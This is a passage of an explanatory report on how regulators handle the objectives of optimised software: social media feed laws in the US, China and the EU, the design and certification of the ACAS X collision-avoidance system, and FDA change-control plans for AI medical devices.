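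NetChoice sued to stop the rules on 23 November, and *NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules* (2026) reports no decision. The group has also sued over a separate New York law that requires warning labels about addictive features (Mion, 2026, *New York hit with lawsuit over state's new social media warning label*). A label changes the interface but not the data or the reward.

### China

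The algorithmic recommendation provisions of China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, took effect in March 2022. They forbid providers to set up algorithmic models that induce addiction or excessive spending, and require them to review their models, data and results regularly. Providers must give users an easy way to turn recommendations off or to get ones that ignore their personal characteristics. Providers whose services can sway public opinion must also file details of their algorithms with the regulator.

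The rule's wording covers the reward function directly, but the provisions set no threshold for addiction, so an engineer can't tell from them whether a given weight on watch time is legal. The maximum fine for most breaches is 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), which is negligible for a large platform. Any force the rule has must come from the regulator's other powers, such as suspending a service.

In December 2025 China's Cyberspace Administration published draft measures on human-like AI, meaning chatbots that act as a friend, partner or relative. The draft barred providers from making it a design goal to replace social contact, control users psychologically or make them dependent. It also required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. The final wording may differ, but "design goal" is close in meaning to "reward function". If a company used RL to train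 a companion and rewarded it for longer conversations, the training code would be good evidence of a breach. A company that rewarded its companion for pleasing users could say that any dependence that followed was never the goal.

### The European Commission against TikTok and Meta

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires very large platforms to assess (Article 34) and reduce (Article 35) the systemic risks of their services. Independent auditors check compliance every year. *Addictive design on online platforms* (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026), a note from the European Parliament's research service, points out that the DSA does not contain the term "addictive design". The Commission relies instead on the duty to consider users' physical and mental well-being.

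The European Commission first applied that duty to addictive design on 6 February 2026. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) names infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender. The Commission wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, build in effective breaks, including at night, and adapt the recommender. On 10 July it reached similar preliminary findings about Facebook and Instagram, this time specifying that the recommender should become "less engagement-oriented", according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

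That phrase covers the objective, but Meta could cut the weight on predicted comments by a tenth and claim to have complied. The Commission faulted TikTok for ignoring how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it. It could use both measures for oversight by comparing them before and after a redesign, at least until a platform began to optimise them. The Commission also judged that screen-time reminders are too easy to dismiss, and that parental controls take time and skill many parents lack. The finding about parental controls is a problem for New York and California, whose laws let a parent's consent switch the personalised feed back on.

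The European Commission issued a second set of findings against TikTok, on minors, also in July, and a third, on "rabbit holes", on 6 November. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* objects that the feed serves more videos about sadness or body image the more someone interacts with them. TikTok already has "dispersion models" that break up runs of similar videos, which in effect constrain the recommender. But Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, finds that TikTok's 2025 risk report doesn't specify how much repetition the models allow. The report cites the number of rule-breaking videos removed as evidence that the risk is under control, but that number can't show whether dispersion works, because dispersion acts on videos that don't break the rules.

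Neither company's addictive-design case appears to have ended in a final decision or binding commitments. A final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. For TikTok, that would be about €1.8 billion, based on Negreiro and Anaç's figure of over €30 billion in turnover. If the Commission counted all of TikTok's parent, ByteDance, the maximum fine would be about $11 billion, based on the hoped-for revenue of $186 billion that Stokel-Walker (2026) cites in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*.

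| Rule | What it forbids or requires | What it reaches | Status, early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 976 | No feed ranked on personal data for minors without parental consent | Data | Feed provisions enforceable; appeal pending |
| New York, SAFE for Kids Act | The same, plus no night-time notifications about such feeds | Data, interface | Starts 25 January 2027; NetChoice has sued |
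| China, recommendation provisions | No models that induce addiction; an off switch | Objective, data | In force since March 2022 |
| China, companion measures (2025 draft) | No dependence as a design goal; a reminder after two hours | Objective, interface | Published for comment in December 2025 |
| EU, DSA cases | Less engagement-oriented ranking; breaks; no default infinite scroll or autoplay | Objective, interface | Preliminary findings only |

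### If the law barred watch time

A legislature could go further and ban feeds for minors from using watch time in their reward. The effect would depend on what else the platform can measure.

Meta told the California court that it predicts how likely a user is to like a post, comment on it or finish a video, and combines the predictions into one score. In its simplest form, the score is

$$\text{score}=\sum_k w_k\,p_k$$

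where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of response $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. In many systems engineers set the weights by hand. RL can set them instead. The Chinese video app Kuaishou does this, as Cai, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*. Each time a user asks for more videos, the system observes the user's profile and history and chooses a set of weights. The videos with the highest combined scores go on the screen. The system learns to minimise the total time between a user's visits, so it favours weights that bring people back sooner. No watch time is needed in that objective.

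An invented example shows how much watch time such a reward could recover. A feed chooses one video from 1,000 candidates, whose expected viewing times follow a bell curve with a mean of 6 minutes and a standard deviation of 2. A random pick yields 6 minutes on average. Picking the video with the longest expected viewing time yields about 12.5 minutes, because the highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve lies, on average, about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean.

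Now the law takes effect, and the platform ranks videos by how likely they are to bring the user back tomorrow. If that signal has a correlation $\rho$ with viewing time, and the two follow a joint bell curve, the expected result is

$$6+\rho\times3.24\times2$$

With $\rho=0.7$ this comes to 10.5 minutes, so ranking by return visits recovers 70% of the viewing time lost to the ban. Suppose the platform adds a second permitted signal, such as shares, that also has a correlation of 0.7 with viewing time but only 0.3 with return visits. An equal mix of the two signals has a correlation of 0.87 with viewing time, which brings the feed back to 11.6 minutes. Real correlations often weaken at the extremes, so the recovery would probably be smaller, but real platforms also have far more than two signals.

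Whether a platform can defeat the law by replacing watch time with return visits depends on what return visits measure. In the video app from the first section, the switch would favour B, the video that fewer people regret, unless A were compulsive enough to bring more people back. The Commission lists frequent opening of the app among its signs of compulsive use, so by its reckoning the switch might replace one symptom with another.

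The American statutes largely avoid this problem. If a feed can't use a teenager's history, it can't learn what holds that teenager's attention, whatever reward it is given. But it also can't learn what the teenager would value.

### What happened when researchers changed the ranking

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest experiments, which were run with Meta during the 2020 US election on about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. For three months, a random group on each platform saw posts in chronological order, newest first, while the rest kept the usual ranking. On Facebook, participants with the usual ranking spent 73% more time than the average American user, and those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, so removing the ranking cut their time by about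 a fifth. On Instagram, it cut their time by about a tenth.

The chronological feed contained less uncivil content on Facebook, but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. It had no significant effect on polarisation or political knowledge. Bagchi and colleagues later objected in the journal *Science* that Meta's emergency measures around the election had reduced untrustworthy news in the standard feed, so the study compared the chronological feed with an algorithm that showed less of this news than usual. The objection weakens the result on news quality, but gives less reason to doubt the drop in time spent, which is the result that matters most for laws like New York's.

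Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared Twitter's engagement ranking with a chronological timeline of the latest tweets from accounts each user followed. In February 2023 they collected tweets from both timelines for 806 users, who rated each tweet without being told which timeline it came from. Among political tweets, 62% of those chosen by the engagement ranking expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological timeline, and 46% expressed hostility to the other political side, compared with 38%. Users slightly preferred the engagement-ranked tweets overall, but not the political ones.

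The researchers then re-ranked the same tweets by whether participants said they wanted to see them. Anger and hostility fell, and so did the share of posts from the other political side. A feed built on stated preference may therefore be calmer and more one-sided. The ratings cover short sessions on one platform, so they can't show how people would behave after a month with the re-ranked feed.

Two newer field experiments found effects on attitudes. In *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to re-order the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 campaign, without needing the platform's cooperation. A language model identified posts that expressed partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes, and the extension moved them down for some participants and up for others.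 Feelings towards the other party became about two points warmer on a 100-point scale when these posts were moved down, and about two points colder when they were moved up. The rest of the platform's ranking stayed as it was, so adding one term, like the regret penalty in the video app, was enough to produce a measurable change.

*The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (Gauthier et al., 2026) reports an experiment that assigned nearly 5,000 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from chronological to algorithmic became more engaged and moved towards conservative positions on several issues. People who switched the other way showed no comparable change, probably because the algorithm had led them to follow new accounts, which they still saw in the chronological feed. This is a problem for SB 976 and the SAFE for Kids Act,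 which exempt followed accounts, because a sixteen-year-old who loses the personalised feed in January will still see posts from accounts they followed because of it.

### Objections and replies

TikTok called the Commission's February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". A more measured objection, which has some merit, is that the evidence of harm is thin. Evergreen Economics, which assessed the economic impact of California's rules, cites studies that link average engagement with feeds to depression, anxiety and body-image concerns, but that link could also exist because unhappy teenagers scroll more. Allcott and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence from an experiment that paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram before the 2020 election. Six weeks away improved an index of emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram, both small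 effects. However, that study and the four feed experiments above all enrolled adults, so they did not measure effects on minors, whom the American laws are meant to protect.

Supporters of regulation cite other kinds of evidence. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) draws on two Amnesty International studies in which TikTok's feed steered children who engaged with mental-health videos towards depressive and suicidal content. The studies show what the feed can recommend, but less about how many children it harms. In March 2026, a US jury also found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design.

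Slaughter and May object that the Commission is forcing companies to redesign their products on a vague legal basis, even though the planned Digital Fairness Act is supposed to deal with addictive design. They add that small businesses depend on these feeds to find customers. The point about vagueness seems right, since a company can't easily comply with a term that the law doesn't define. But the Commission would have trouble writing a precise rule that still worked after engineers swapped one metric for another, as described above, whereas a duty to reduce a risk would still apply.

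Some critics object that teenagers want these feeds. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Mackey (2026) argues in *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights* that SB 976 denies young people tools they use to find speech. The California Attorney General's office replies that minors can still search, follow accounts and read a chronological feed. This reply is incomplete, because it is hard to find good videos on a huge platform by search alone. Milli and colleagues' results also partly support the objection, since people liked the engagement ranking slightly better overall. NetChoice adds that age checks burden adults, though New York requires platforms to offer a check that needs no government ID.

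In the American courts the main dispute is about free speech. In 2024 the Supreme Court treated a platform's content moderation as protected expression, but left open whether a feed that responds only to users' behaviour is protected too. The platforms argue that it is, and that their employees exercised judgement in choosing engagement as the objective. Judge Edward Davila rejected this in August. He reasoned that a platform shows someone cat videos because a model predicts that this person will watch them, not because its executives like cats. In his view, the feed is "merely a mirror" of users' interests, and choosing to maximise engagement conveys no message about any post. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that supported California, also describes maximising engagement as a content-agnostic choice. The legal scholar Clay Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive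 Rights*, sees the ruling as a setback for both platforms' speech rights and minors' access to lawful content.

If the Ninth Circuit accepts Davila's reasoning, legislatures will have more room to regulate rewards based on engagement, because choosing such a reward would not count as speech. The reasoning fits a score made of likes, comments and completed videos better than one that also penalises partisan hostility, as Piccardi and colleagues' did, because the penalty depends on someone's judgment of what the posts say. A platform that added such a penalty on its critics' advice could therefore have a stronger constitutional claim than one that maximised watch time.

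## Certifying a collision-avoidance system built from a cost function

The feed laws leave platforms to choose their own objective, but the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), funded the design of one. It paid MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to develop ACAS X, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X, which tells airline pilots to climb, descend or level off when another aircraft gets too close. Its advice comes from numerical costs that engineers chose and then adjusted over many rounds of simulation.

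ACAS X is meant to replace TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which large airliners carry worldwide. Engineers wrote the TCAS logic by hand over several decades. According to *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010), by 2010 nobody could say why some of its rules were there. The last version contained only a few changes but took nearly six years to develop and validate.

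### From costs to advice

ACAS X treats an encounter between aircraft as a Markov decision process, the mathematical model that underlies most RL. The model consists of states, actions, the probability of moving from one state to another, and a cost for each step. *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011) describes a prototype whose state has five parts: the altitude difference, each aircraft's vertical speed, the seconds left until they pass, and the advice currently on display. The prototype used the following costs:

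| Event | Cost |
| --- | --- |
| Near-collision | 1 |
| Alerting the pilot | 0.01 |
| Reversing the advice (from climb to descend, say) | 0.01 |
| Strengthening the advice | 0.009 |
| Each second without an alert | −0.0001 |

By convention, a near-collision means that two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. A computer then finds the cheapest action in every state by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the moment the aircraft pass:

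$$J_k(s)=\min_a\left[C(s,a)+\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,J_{k-1}(s')\right]$$

Here $J_k(s)$ is the lowest expected total cost from state $s$ with $k$ seconds to go, $C(s,a)$ is the immediate cost of action $a$, and $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s'$. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) reports that the calculation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes. In flight, the system estimates the state once a second, looks up the expected cost of each action and issues the action with the lowest.

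ACAS X therefore plans with a known model rather than learning by trial and error. Engineers supply $T$ from data on how aircraft and pilots behave, and the table stays fixed in flight. An RL system would have to estimate the same expected costs from experience. But a cost is a reward with the sign reversed, so the designers of ACAS X, like those of an RL system, had to decide how to weigh different outcomes against each other. A developer quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation says that a system that alerted pilots constantly would in theory be perfectly safe. Pilots would soon ignore it, so somebody has to decide how many unnecessary alerts to accept to prevent one near-collision.

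The model's assumptions can also produce odd behaviour. The prototype never alerted in the last five seconds before a collision, because the model assumed that pilots take exactly five seconds to respond, so an alert would only add cost. Engineers found this by plotting the best action for each altitude and time, and corrected it by allowing for faster responses. The same plots showed that when an intruder was at nearly the same altitude, the system waited to see which aircraft would end up higher. The waiting surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years, but it was sensible because it avoids advice that the system would later have to reverse.

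### Moving one weight

In a hypothetical encounter, the chance of a near-collision is 5% if the system stays silent and 0.2% if it alerts. If a near-collision costs 1, an alert costs 0.01, and other costs are ignored, the expected cost is 0.05 for staying silent and $0.01+0.002=0.012$ for alerting, so the system alerts. If the designers raise the cost of an alert to 0.10, the expected cost of alerting becomes 0.102 and the system stays silent. The designers therefore accept up to 100 alerts to prevent one near-collision when an alert costs 0.01, but only 10 when it costs 0.10.

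Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos say they chose their costs "somewhat arbitrarily", but they tested this change with a version of the prototype built to tolerate errors in its model. They simulated encounters based on nine months of US radar data.

| System | Alerts per 1,000 encounters | Near-collisions per 100,000 encounters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TCAS | 929 | 1,130 |
| Prototype, alert cost 0.01 | 963 | about 30 |
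| Prototype, alert cost 0.10 | 831 | 290 |

The higher weight saved about 51 alerts for each additional near-collision, which lies between the two exchange rates, as it should. Both settings produced far fewer near-collisions than TCAS, so a test that asked only whether the new system was safer than the old one would have passed either. (The encounters were unusually dangerous by design, hence the high alert rates, and the approved system uses different weights.)

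### Fifteen months of tuning

*Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes how the team at Lincoln Laboratory then tuned the weights, in nine rounds over fifteen months. In each round, a computer generated a new table from a set of costs. The team ran the table through millions of simulated encounters to measure safety, and through more than 100,000 encounters recorded around busy airports to see how much it would disrupt normal flying. Experts inspected individual encounters for advice that pilots would find confusing or hard to trust, and ranked the faults. The engineers then changed the costs that seemed responsible before the next round.

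The first table reversed its advice nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter it did so ten times in 21 seconds without resolving the conflict. The engineers raised the cost of a reversal and made the cost of a second reversal infinite, which turned that penalty into a constraint. Another fault lasted for three rounds. ACAS X issued fewer alerts than TCAS overall, but more of them ordered a climb or descent that would take the aircraft off its path, so the number of alerts was a poor measure of disruption. To fix this, the engineers raised the general cost of alerting and added a cost that grew with the difference between the advised vertical speed and the current one.

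By the ninth round, ACAS X had cut the risk of a near-collision to 1.48% of the risk with no system, which is 59% lower than the 3.60% for TCAS. Disruptive alerts fell by 28% and advice to cross the other aircraft's altitude by 53%. Holland and colleagues give two figures for the fall in all alerts, 59% and 50%, and two for reversals, 65% and 68%. Strengthened advice became 6% more common, even though the team had required ACAS X to match or beat TCAS on every metric. The team accepted this because ACAS X starts with the mildest advice that looks safe and strengthens it only if necessary.

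These results have two limitations. The team reported them on the same metrics it had been tuning for, and the recorded encounters were ones in which TCAS had issued an alert, so they cannot be used to measure how often ACAS X alerts when TCAS would not have.

### A second set of tests

A later European study dealt with much of this. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) tested ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, on simulated encounters equivalent to about thirty billion flight hours. EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, built the simulations from European radar data and also replayed recorded encounters in which either system would have alerted.

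Alerts again fell, by about 60%, but the gain in safety was smaller. The safety benefit was 16% to 24% greater than that of TCAS when pilots followed the advice, and about 47% greater when one pilot ignored it. The software and the encounters both differed from those of 2013, so tuning may not explain the whole gap between 59% and 24%. Still, anyone relying only on the developers' figures would have expected a larger improvement in Europe.

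EUROCONTROL also lists cases where TCAS did better. TCAS was slightly safer between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft carried a collision-avoidance system. It also issued advice in 97% of very close encounters, compared with 85% for ACAS Xa. The encounters where ACAS Xa gave no advice all involved aircraft converging very slowly, and the simulations showed no harm to safety, but EUROCONTROL recommended that training material warn pilots about them. It judged ACAS Xa acceptable and asked for it to be monitored in service.

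*A Systematic Performance Evaluation of TCAS II and ACAS Xa* (van Beek, 2021), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, found that ACAS Xa generally had the lower probability of a near-collision, but that its performance was more sensitive to slow or absent pilot responses and to altitude errors. This is consistent with EUROCONTROL's result, since a system can lose some of its advantage as conditions worsen and still perform better. But the size of the benefit depends on the pilot model, which the engineers also chose.

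### How the standard reached the FAA's rulebook

RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe write the technical standards that aviation authorities use to approve avionics. They developed the ACAS X standard together, and EUROCAE published the European edition of these minimum operational performance standards (MOPS), *MOPS for ACAS Xa with ACAS Xo functionality*, in October 2018. The two bodies had to amend the standard within a year. EUROCAE's *MOPS for ACAS Xa with ACAS Xo functionality Change 1* (2019) corrected problems that companies found when they first built the system.

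The FAA adopted the standard through a Technical Standard Order, which sets out what a manufacturer's unit must do to win approval. The order took effect on 28 February 2020, about eleven years after formal research began. Maggard (2023) reported in an FAA presentation, *Collision Avoidance Systems*, that by September 2023 the agency had approved no units and received no applications. Airlines could comply by keeping TCAS. The European Union (2025) accepted ACAS Xa as an alternative in February 2025. According to the House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act Section by Section*, a 2026 bill in the US Congress would set up a committee to consider making ACAS Xa compulsory.

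Regulators and industry experts judged the system's behaviour, and engineers changed the weights in the cost function until that behaviour was acceptable. Kochenderfer and colleagues had predicted in 2010 that simulations and flight tests would remain central to certification, but that engineers might be unable to read the optimised logic and would also need to trust the method that generated it. Sunberg, Kochenderfer and Pavone (2016) note that regulators are often wary of directly optimised controllers, and that the tools for validating the replacement for TCAS took a lot of time and money to develop.

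### What DO-178C checks

A unit's software must also satisfy the aviation authorities' requirements for airborne code. Developers usually do this by following DO-178C, a standard RTCA published in 2011. It sorts software into five levels according to the worst effect of a failure, from Level A (catastrophic) to Level E (no effect on safety). For the higher levels, developers must trace each requirement through the design to the code and tests, and trace the code back to a requirement, so that everything in the program has a reason to be there.

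The amount of testing also depends on the level. At Level C, tests must execute every statement in the code. At Level B, they must also exercise both outcomes of every decision, and at Level A, they must show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. The FAA requires Level B for ACAS Xa software whose failure could lead to missing or wrong advice without a warning to the crew. Maggard reports that manufacturers and some of the FAA's own certification offices kept classifying the unannounced loss of TCAS as minor, or as having no effect on safety. That mistake reduces the testing the software must undergo.

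ACAS X fits DO-178C fairly well because the program that reads the table is short. But DO-178C is a standard for checking whether software meets its requirements, and the table is part of the requirements. If the committee had approved a table with the wrong alert cost, a manufacturer could have implemented it correctly, passed every test and sold a system with ten times as many near-collisions. Only the simulations and expert reviews could have caught the error.

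A learned neural network is harder to certify this way. No single number inside it corresponds to a requirement, so there is little to trace. Tests of the code also prove much less, because a network applies much the same sequence of multiplications and additions to every input. A handful of tests can execute the whole program without revealing how it behaves in millions of other situations. Developers often use learning because they can't write down the behaviour they want. Researchers have compressed tables for a drone version of ACAS X into small neural networks and proved that some of these networks always satisfy certain rules. Such proofs help if someone can state the rule and the network is small enough for the proof to finish.

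### Guidance on machine learning

At the start of 2026, neither Europe nor the United States had a settled way to certify learned software in aircraft, though the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) was further ahead than US regulators. Its 2024 concept paper covered systems that assist people or work alongside them, and set out how developers should manage training data, test a trained model and explain its outputs. In November 2025 EASA proposed formal guidance based on this work and invited comments into February 2026. Both documents cover supervised and unsupervised learning, and leave RL for later.

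The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance separates "learned" systems, which developers train and then freeze, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in use, and proposes starting with the simpler, learned kind. The roadmap is a plan for producing guidance, so a manufacturer cannot certify a product by following it. American and European industry committees have also been writing a joint process standard, which starts with supervised learning. An airliner controller trained by RL would therefore have no dedicated route to approval from American or European regulators. Its developers could still negotiate special conditions with a regulator, but they would have to explain how they had checked the reward, and none of these documents contains a worked-out method for doing that.

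### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation's procedures also depend on who carries them out. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, a faulty sensor activated MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when the nose appeared too high. MCAS was written by hand and used no learning. It relied on one sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly.

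The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, as US law allows. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and foreign regulators, found in 2019 that the certification documents did not properly reflect how MCAS had changed, and that the FAA's staff did not know enough about MCAS to judge it independently.

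The inquiries also faulted Boeing's assumption that a crew would recognise an unwanted MCAS activation and respond within about four seconds. The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the outcome catastrophic. Boeing employees who held delegated authority knew about this and did not tell the FAA. The committee also cited an internal Boeing survey from 2016 in which 39% of the delegated employees who replied said they perceived undue pressure.

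An advisory committee appointed by the US transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was sound and that the FAA had followed its procedures. That is a weak defence, because it means that an aircraft with a fatal flaw could be certified even when everyone followed the procedure. But the FAA could not inspect every part of an airliner with its own staff, and a regulator of recommender systems would have an even greater shortage of engineers. In December 2020 Congress kept delegation but tightened it, giving the FAA more control over the people who hold delegated authority and requiring manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information.

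ACAS X had some protection against this kind of failure. Its designers also had to assume how quickly pilots respond, but EUROCONTROL and van Beek could try other response times in a simulator that Lincoln Laboratory did not control, whereas the crucial number for MCAS stayed largely within Boeing.

### Would this work for commercial software?

The best argument for copying aviation certification is that it makes designers defend a trade-off before the public bears the consequences. The ACAS X team had to compare its system with the existing one on many metrics, several of which conflicted, and an outside body repeated the comparison with its own data. A regulator could ask for the same kind of comparison from a video platform that wanted to replace its feed for teenagers. It could also follow DO-178C and demand more evidence where failure would do more harm, so a shopping app would face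 lighter checks than a companion chatbot.

The ACAS X process was very slow, however. Computing the table took minutes and tuning the weights took fifteen months, but the standard took years, and the first buyers came years after that. If EUROCONTROL's estimates are right, the delay made flying less safe than it could have been. Commercial developers may retrain a model every night, and they could hardly wait for a committee to approve each version. Approving certain kinds of change in advance might help, as medical regulators have tried to do. Legislators can also make the problem worse by writing design details into law. Staff at the NTSB, the US accident investigator, worried that the 2026 bill was too prescriptive and might harm the introduction of ACAS Xa.

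Aviation also has unusual agreement about its goals. Every airline wants to avoid collisions, and manufacturers can share one table without giving away a commercial advantage. A platform's reward, however, is among its most valuable secrets, and its owners, users and regulators disagree about what the reward should be. They also have no accepted threshold for harm from a feed, such as making a teenager miserable, comparable to aviation's 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

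Simulation may be the hardest part to copy. Engineers can replay a recorded encounter with different advice because they know a good deal about how an aircraft moves when its pilot climbs. A recording of a teenager's evening on a video app doesn't reveal what the teenager would have done if shown different videos. A platform could find out by running an experiment on real users, but some of them would be using the new feed before anyone had certified it.

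## Approving medical software that keeps changing

Aviation authorities could approve ACAS X as a fixed table. An RL system is harder to certify if its maker keeps retraining it or it keeps learning in use, because each update can change its behaviour in situations the update was not meant to affect.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices and much medical software, tries to handle software that keeps changing by approving changes before they happen. Normally a manufacturer must apply again before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress created an exception for changes that follow a "predetermined change control plan", which the manufacturer submits with its application for the device. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the exception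 applies only if the device remains safe and effective.

### What a manufacturer settles in advance

The FDA published guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their risks. Plans are voluntary, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised one risks having its device seized, according to the FDA's 2024 text.

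Under that text, the manufacturer should propose a few changes, each specific enough to test. It should also say whether software or a person will make each change, how often, and whether every hospital will get the same version. Suitable changes include retraining on new data from the same kind of patients, accepting images from another make of scanner, or adding an input such as age. The changes must not alter the device's intended use.

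The manufacturer also chooses the test data, metrics and pass mark beforehand, and keeps the test data away from its developers. It compares each new version with both the previous version and the original. The comparison with the original matters because small losses add up. If each update could be two percentage points worse than the last, five updates could lower performance by ten points. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) constructed such a case in *AEGIS*, which proposes a system for monitoring medical AI. A model's sensitivity, the share of true cases it detects, fell from 0.723 to 0.702. That was still above their absolute minimum of 0.65, but the model went to doctors for review because of the comparison with the original.

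If a change fails its test, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the change. The manufacturer may test again if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. This is reasonable when a file was corrupt, but it also gives a company some room to keep testing until the change passes.

The FDA uses hypothetical devices to illustrate the limits of what a plan allows. One detects when intensive-care patients become unstable, and its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms. If the retrained model can also predict instability before it starts, the manufacturer needs a new application to advertise that ability. Another device analyses photographs of skin lesions for doctors. Its plan covers new smartphones whose cameras are good enough, but not a thermal camera or a version for patients. A change listed in the plan can also fall outside it if the manufacturer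 does not test the change as promised.

The FDA says it will consider plans for software that updates itself, and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on the updates. But Afdideh and colleagues report that manufacturers generally lock their AI devices after authorisation. So there is little experience with devices that keep updating themselves in use, which is the case that matters most for RL.

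### New data inside the plan, a new reward outside it

Suppose an RL system advises doctors on ventilator settings for 48 hours. It earns 1 point for every hour in which the patient's blood oxygen stays in a target range. Its plan allows retraining every six months on new patients of the same kind, with the same reward. A new version passes unless it keeps patients in range for over two hours less than the original did. Retraining on 5,000 new patients is allowed under this plan.

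The manufacturer then decides that patients should come off the ventilator sooner, and subtracts 0.3 points for every hour on it. For one typical patient, the system has two options (all the numbers are invented):

| | Slow weaning | Fast weaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hours in oxygen range | 46 | 42 |
| Hours on the ventilator | 40 | 24 |
| Original reward | 46 | 42 |
| Reward with the new penalty | 34 | 34.8 |

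The system now recommends fast weaning. The data, users and intended use are the same as before, but the plan lists retraining and not a new objective, so the manufacturer would probably have to apply again. The old test would also catch the change, because the patient loses four hours in range, but it would miss it if the plan allowed a five-hour loss. The test also doesn't count patients who come off the ventilator too early and have to go back on it. That is the obvious danger of fast weaning, but nobody thought to measure it when the reward didn't favor speed.

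The answer is only "probably" because the FDA's list of modifications a manufacturer might plan includes "loss functions", which are supervised learning's closest equivalent to a reward. The manufacturer could have asked in advance for permission to set the penalty anywhere between 0 and 0.2, giving a reason and a suitable test. This patient's recommendation changes only when the penalty is above 0.25. But none of the FDA's examples involves a new loss function, so it is hard to guess how wide a range the agency would accept.

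### One update, and how few companies plan for them

An update to Fibresolve shows how much a plan can cover when the objective stays the same. Fibresolve is software that reads chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024, together with a plan for updating it. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for the manufacturer, describe the second version in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*. It adds a new type of neural network and takes account of age, sex and lung capacity. They ran both versions on the same 300 patients. The new version identified 37 of the 83 people who had the disease, up from 34, and correctly ruled it out in 191 of the other 217, up from 188.

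These differences could easily be chance, but the plan did not require an improvement. The new version had to meet the same accuracy targets as the original device and be no more than ten percentage points worse than it, and it passed that comparison comfortably. Ten points is a loose margin, equal to about eight of the 83 patients. The 300 patients were also the ones in the study behind the original authorisation. The developers trained the new network on other people, but the company already knew how its first version had performed on this group.

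Most companies don't use plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) counts 28 plans among the 168 AI devices that the agency authorised in 2024. In a later study, which RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported on in 2026, Dabek and colleagues also found that most manufacturers had no plan. They called this a "missed opportunity".

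### The EU's rules for systems that continue to learn

The EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI, which includes many medical devices, to put it through a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before selling it. A substantial modification triggers a new assessment. The fourth paragraph of *Article 43* makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes to these systems do not count as substantial if the provider specified them at the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. Under *Recital 128*, a change of software architecture or intended purpose would normally make the system a new one.

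The ventilator software could therefore keep retraining under a documented procedure. The new penalty would need another assessment if it might affect compliance with the Act and the provider had not planned for it.

Article 15(4) requires providers of systems that continue to learn to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. If a system wrongly advises doctors to give less fluid and they comply, the next batch of records will contain fewer patients who received more, so retraining will have less evidence that the advice was wrong. The provision is well suited to this problem, but it does not cover the system's objective, and a system trained on perfectly balanced records can still pursue a bad reward.

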